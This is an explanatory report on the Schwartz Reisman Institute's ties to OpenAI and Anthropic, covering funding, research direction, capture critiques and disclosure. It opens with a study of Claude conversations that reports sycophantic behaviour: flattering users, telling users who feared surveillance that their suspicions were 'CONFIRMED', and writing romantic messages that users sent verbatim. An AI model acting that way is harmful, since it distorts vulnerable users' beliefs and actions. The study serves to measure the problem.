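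A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest on a four-point scale from "none" to "severe". Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the ratings mostly measure the potential for harm. The researchers searched separately for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

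| What the researchers measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as a user in acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any type, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
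| Moderate or severe potential of any type, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort users' beliefs. Most of the problem was flattery, and outright invention was less common. In some conversations, Claude told users who believed they were being watched that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote romantic messages for people who seemed to send them word for word.

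In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for harm. This is a concern because companies use people's preferences to train their models. The researchers also tested a model that scores responses for training, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged the problem much.

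Problematic conversations made up a growing share of the sample of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models at about that time, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

These figures are rough estimates. The researchers report that over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-point scale, where "mild" and "moderate" would count as a match. They also saw only single conversations, so they couldn't tell what most people did afterwards.

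The study also doesn't test the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*. It measures what happens to individuals in a chat, while the earlier paper is about people losing their place in the economy and the state. Sharma and colleagues say this loss could happen with or without the problems they measured. But they suggest the two could be connected, because if people who rely on AI in this way outcompete those who don't, more of society's work could drift away from human values.

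Anthropic supplied the conversations, and its employees did most of the work. Mrinank Sharma led the project, did all the experimental analysis and wrote most of the paper. Miles McCain helped with the technical work. Duvenaud and Douglas, the two authors from outside the company, supervised the project and helped with the writing and framing.

Outsiders could not have done this study without Anthropic's cooperation, because the conversations are private. They could have studied chats volunteered or posted online, or run experiments with paid participants, but these would not show how common a problem is among ordinary users. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales, so another AI company could repeat the analysis on its own chatbot. Checking the original figures would be harder, since Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time.

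## How far the ties changed the institute, and what critics say

If working with OpenAI or Anthropic changed what SRI studies, its programme should have changed after each tie began, in ways that nothing else explains well. This is hard to test for Hadfield because her work for OpenAI began at about the time SRI opened. There is no earlier SRI programme to use for comparison, so her own previous work has to serve instead. The comparison is easier for Grosse and Duvenaud, who became chairs when SRI was five years old.

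### Hadfield's programme

SRI's plans under Hadfield closely matched her own interests. Its *Strategic Plan 2021–2024* (2021) set four objectives: interdisciplinary research, new fields of study, "regulatory innovation" and AI for social good. Regulatory innovation included setting up regulatory markets and encouraging private certification and auditing. SRI planned to measure its success by counting the governance schemes it inspired that governments, companies or civil society groups adopted or piloted.

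The Rockefeller Foundation paid for some of this work. Its first grant, of $210,000, ran from May 2020 to August 2021 and covered research papers, project briefs and an online meeting on how to build systems for governing AI, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *The Governing Council of the University of Toronto 2020* (2020). A second grant, of $350,000, continued the work until September 2023. SRI had its own reason to seek such money, because the agreement behind its founding gift set a target of at least $1 million a year in outside funding by the third year, rising to $2 million by the tenth.

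Hadfield also co-chaired a World Economic Forum working group on AI certification from 2020 to 2024, and in 2024 SRI published a report on certification by her and 18 co-authors. Her CV lists a session at SRI on communications strategy for regulatory markets in June 2025, 18 months after she stepped down as director. Interest in regulatory markets at SRI therefore outlasted her directorship, though by 2025 she was also advising Fathom, which was promoting a version of the idea in California.

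OpenAI probably had little to do with SRI's interest in regulatory markets, since Hadfield gave a talk on "Markets for Rules" a month before the company was founded. In 2008 she had published an article on how lawyers' control of their own market held back innovation. Her earlier work also helps explain why the 2021 plan aimed to stop existing laws from unnecessarily blocking AI innovation, an aim that could look like a favour to industry. The plan's main examples were rules that slowed the sharing of health data, including during the pandemic.

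In other respects the plan was quite unlike a frontier lab's agenda. The harms it described were mostly things like facial recognition, misinformation and biased decisions, and it didn't discuss catastrophic risks from advanced AI. SRI asked in the plan why machine learning engineers don't need a licence when civil engineers do. It also objected that technology companies were building filters for harmful content according to "their private commercial interests", and wanted independent organisations to build them too. OpenAI's influence is easier to see in the papers on AI safety that Hadfield wrote with its staff than in anything SRI planned.

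### The turn to AI safety

SRI changed more obviously in 2024. Two computer scientists who study AI safety succeeded a professor of law and strategic management, and SRI created a second chair to appoint both. Lie told the University of Toronto that one of his top priorities was to make SRI and the university the primary places in Canada, "and perhaps in the world", for AI safety research. In its 2021 plan, SRI expected to expand into biotechnology in its second five years. SRI says its plan for 2025–2028 instead centres on safe AI systems, data integrity and the social impacts of technology.

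Many things other than Anthropic could explain this. The University of Toronto's *Achieving alignment*, published about a year after ChatGPT's release, describes how alignment had gone from an obscure research question to a matter of public debate. In November 2023, Hinton spoke to a full Convocation Hall at the university about whether digital intelligence would replace biological intelligence. The Canadian government was planning an AI safety institute.

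Public money was available too. In August 2023 Canada's natural sciences research council, NSERC, formed a research partnership with the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the country's electronic intelligence agency. The two agencies later awarded $5.6 million over four years to Lie and 18 collaborators, five of them also at SRI, for research on safe and secure AI, according to the University of Toronto. An institute for technology and society at Hinton's university would have found all this hard to ignore.

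In its 2024 announcement, the Schwartz Reisman Institute wrote that Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist and one of its associate directors, had played a leadership role in steering it towards AI safety. Her biography on the institute's website lists no job at an AI company. In 2024 she co-wrote a paper in *Science* on managing extreme risks from AI with Hadfield, Hinton and others.

SRI's researchers were already working on alignment before the 2024 appointments. Two of the university's examples in *Achieving alignment* are Grosse's research on influence functions and a method Duvenaud co-developed for checking what data a developer has used to train a model. This work predates their chairs at SRI, but both men already had links to Anthropic by then, so it doesn't show that the institute's interest in alignment arose independently of the company.

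The most likely explanation is that SRI wanted experts on AI safety, and two of the strongest candidates in Toronto were already working with a lab. If so, the ties to Anthropic came with SRI's new direction and didn't cause it. They may still have affected what SRI meant by "safety". Before their appointments, Grosse and Duvenaud researched how very capable models behave, which is also what Anthropic employed them to study. A chair who specialised in surveillance or labour would probably have taken the institute in a different direction.

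### Research with other backers

Much of SRI's work has no obvious connection to either lab. Lie has long collaborated with Lisa Austin, an associate director, on digital privacy and data trusts, which manage data on other people's behalf. Both were among SRI's first research leads. SRI's 2024 announcement describes their work without naming a funder.

The largest of the newer projects is Florea AI, which two SRI research leads, Karina Vold and Ashton Anderson, run with Louis Tay of Purdue University. SRI's article *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing* describes a plan to design chatbots that are good for people psychologically and to develop ways to measure their effects. The researchers worry that companies train models to give answers that users like in the moment but that may not help them in the long run. Sharma and colleagues found signs of the same problem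 in Claude's conversations. SRI now has some people studying the problem with Anthropic's data, while the Florea AI team studies it with foundation funding.

In August 2026, SRI appointed Kaitlyn Regehr of University College London as its first Global Fellow. She will lead a public education campaign about how AI affects society, especially children and young people. Her earlier research contributed to the UK's Online Safety Act, according to SRI's *Kaitlyn Regehr appointed as inaugural SRI Global Fellow*. Other research leads are working on human rights and on trust in AI. The University of Toronto's *Meet the Moment* sets out further plans for SRI, including research on workforce transition and equity.

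| Work | Funding | Funder |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance, 2020–2023 | $560,000 in two grants | Rockefeller Foundation |
| Hadfield's research on content recommendations, 2022–2023 | $675,000 | Meta |
| Lie's project on safe and secure AI | $5.6 million over four years | NSERC and CSE |
| Hinton's AI safety advocacy | US$700,000 | Good Ventures |
| Florea AI | US$3.6 million over three years | Templeton Foundation |

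None of these grants came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The labs mainly contributed jobs, access to models and data, and co-authors, which don't appear in a list of grants.

### The general case against industry ties

There seems to be no published criticism specifically of SRI's ties to OpenAI or Anthropic. That may mean people who know about them don't object, or that few people outside Toronto have paid attention. However, some arguments from the substantial literature on industry influence over AI research and policy apply to arrangements like SRI's.

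For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from academia, government and civil society about regulatory capture in the United States. By the paper's definition, a policy is a case of capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about.

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13. Interviewees said that companies can steer policy discussions towards some problems and away from others, and can set the standards and measurements that everyone else uses. Ten interviews raised academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who go on to influence policymakers. These numbers reflect the concerns of a small group of experts, none from industry, and don't measure how often capture happens.

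SRI is well placed to pass on this kind of influence. Lie and Duvenaud advise the Canadian government on AI safety, and Duvenaud told the university in 2024 that he wanted SRI to be "equipped and credible" when governments needed help with policy. If his time at Anthropic affected which risks he thinks are urgent, he could pass that view on to ministers without anyone at the company lobbying for it. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, this would be capture only if it led to a policy that harmed the public, and there is no evidence that it has.

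Duvenaud has also criticised the labs, calling their formal safety efforts narrow. That is good evidence that his ties to Anthropic didn't dictate his conclusions. It is weaker evidence that they didn't shape his research agenda, because his argument about gradual disempowerment assumes, as the labs do, that AI will become able to do almost everything people do. But Hinton reached similar views about how capable AI could become, and he left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks.

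Wei and colleagues also list the capture of private regulators among the ways that companies exert influence. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger in their own scheme.

### The Toronto figures

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), one of the best-known critiques of technology companies' money in universities, compared the companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. Mohamed Abdalla was then in the University of Toronto's computer science department, where Grosse and Duvenaud teach.

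The pair searched the websites and CVs of research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for links to 14 large technology companies. OpenAI was on their list, but Anthropic didn't exist yet. They found the following for Toronto's 62 professors:

| Link to a large technology company | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes, as a share of known cases | Yes, as a share of all 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
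| Research grant or award | 17 | 15 | 30 | 53% | 27% |
| Any financial link, including past jobs and student funding | 29 | 5 | 28 | 85% | 47% |

Because many professors' status is unknown, the true share with a grant or award could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the unknown professors had one, to 76%, if all of them did. For any financial link, the range is 47% to 92%, and this broader measure treats a student internship decades ago the same as a current job. Professors who win awards may also be more likely to list them online, which would push up the share among known cases.

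Even the lowest of these figures shows that company ties are common, so Grosse and Duvenaud are less unusual in their department than they might seem. But the figures can't show whether the ties changed anyone's research. On that question, Abdalla and Abdalla rely on studies from other fields, such as medicine, and on leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". They stress that they aren't questioning individual researchers' integrity. They worry that academics adapt their plans to what companies will fund and absorb a company's outlook by spending time there, which they think encourages people to treat social problems as technical ones. A critic of SRI could make a similar point about its decision to replace a legal scholar with two computer scientists.

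Abdalla and Abdalla don't think disclosure solves the problem. They favour "sequestration", which means ending or severely limiting financial relationships between researchers and the industry. Under a strict version, Hadfield could not have advised OpenAI while running SRI, and Grosse would have to choose between his two posts. Duvenaud could have become a chair only after leaving Anthropic.

### What SRI would lose by staying away

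A rule like that would hinder research that depends on a lab's cooperation, as Grosse's work on influence functions at Anthropic and Duvenaud's study of Claude conversations did. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies open up their systems, and that academics who want to do it must therefore accept conflicts of interest. Wei and colleagues likewise think some industry participation in policymaking is desirable, because regulators need the technical knowledge.

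Academics who work with a lab may also be able to make it safer. This is easier to show for Duvenaud, whose team built evaluations that Anthropic had committed to, than for Hadfield, whose advice to OpenAI is mostly private.

The weakness in this defence is that a company can withdraw access at any time, so a researcher who depends on it has a reason to avoid upsetting the company. Abdalla and Abdalla want laws forcing companies to let unaffiliated academics study their systems. Wei and colleagues suggest independent funding and better academic access to computing power and data. Either approach would let a university keep most of the benefits of a lab tie while depending less on the lab. Until one is adopted, the best an institute can do is probably to have a mix of people who work for labs and people who don't. SRI has such a mix, since its director and most of its research leads don't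 work for a lab.

### Disclosure and the Meta grant

SRI disclosed Grosse's and Duvenaud's work with Anthropic when it appointed them, and its leadership page still mentioned the work in April 2026. But SRI presented the connection as a qualification rather than a possible conflict of interest. In the 2024 announcement, it called Anthropic "an AI safety and research company" without mentioning that the company also sells AI models. Nor did SRI say in the announcement whether Anthropic was paying them, how they would divide their time, or what conditions the university had set.

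Those details would help outsiders more than knowing only that a tie exists. It matters, for example, whether Anthropic can review Grosse's university papers before he publishes them, and whether he steps aside when SRI makes decisions that affect the company. The university may well have rules for such cases, but readers couldn't tell from the announcement.

Hadfield's CV lists a $675,000 grant from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for "Improving Value Alignment for Content Recommendations" in 2022 and 2023. This raises a different issue from her advisory role at OpenAI, because Meta was funding research on a subject in which it had a large commercial interest, since its platforms depend on recommending content. The grant was larger than SRI's two Rockefeller grants combined. The CV names SRI in connection with the Rockefeller grants but not with Meta's, which may have gone to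 Hadfield's own research.

SRI had already called for research on recommendation systems that promote "healthy, safe, equitable communities" in its 2021 plan, so the subject didn't come from Meta. But in the same plan, SRI warned against leaving such technology to companies with a commercial interest in it, and a year later its director, Hadfield, was taking money from Meta, one of those companies, to study it. Hadfield has since co-written a paper on how recommendation systems distort the expression of public opinion, an unflattering subject for Meta.
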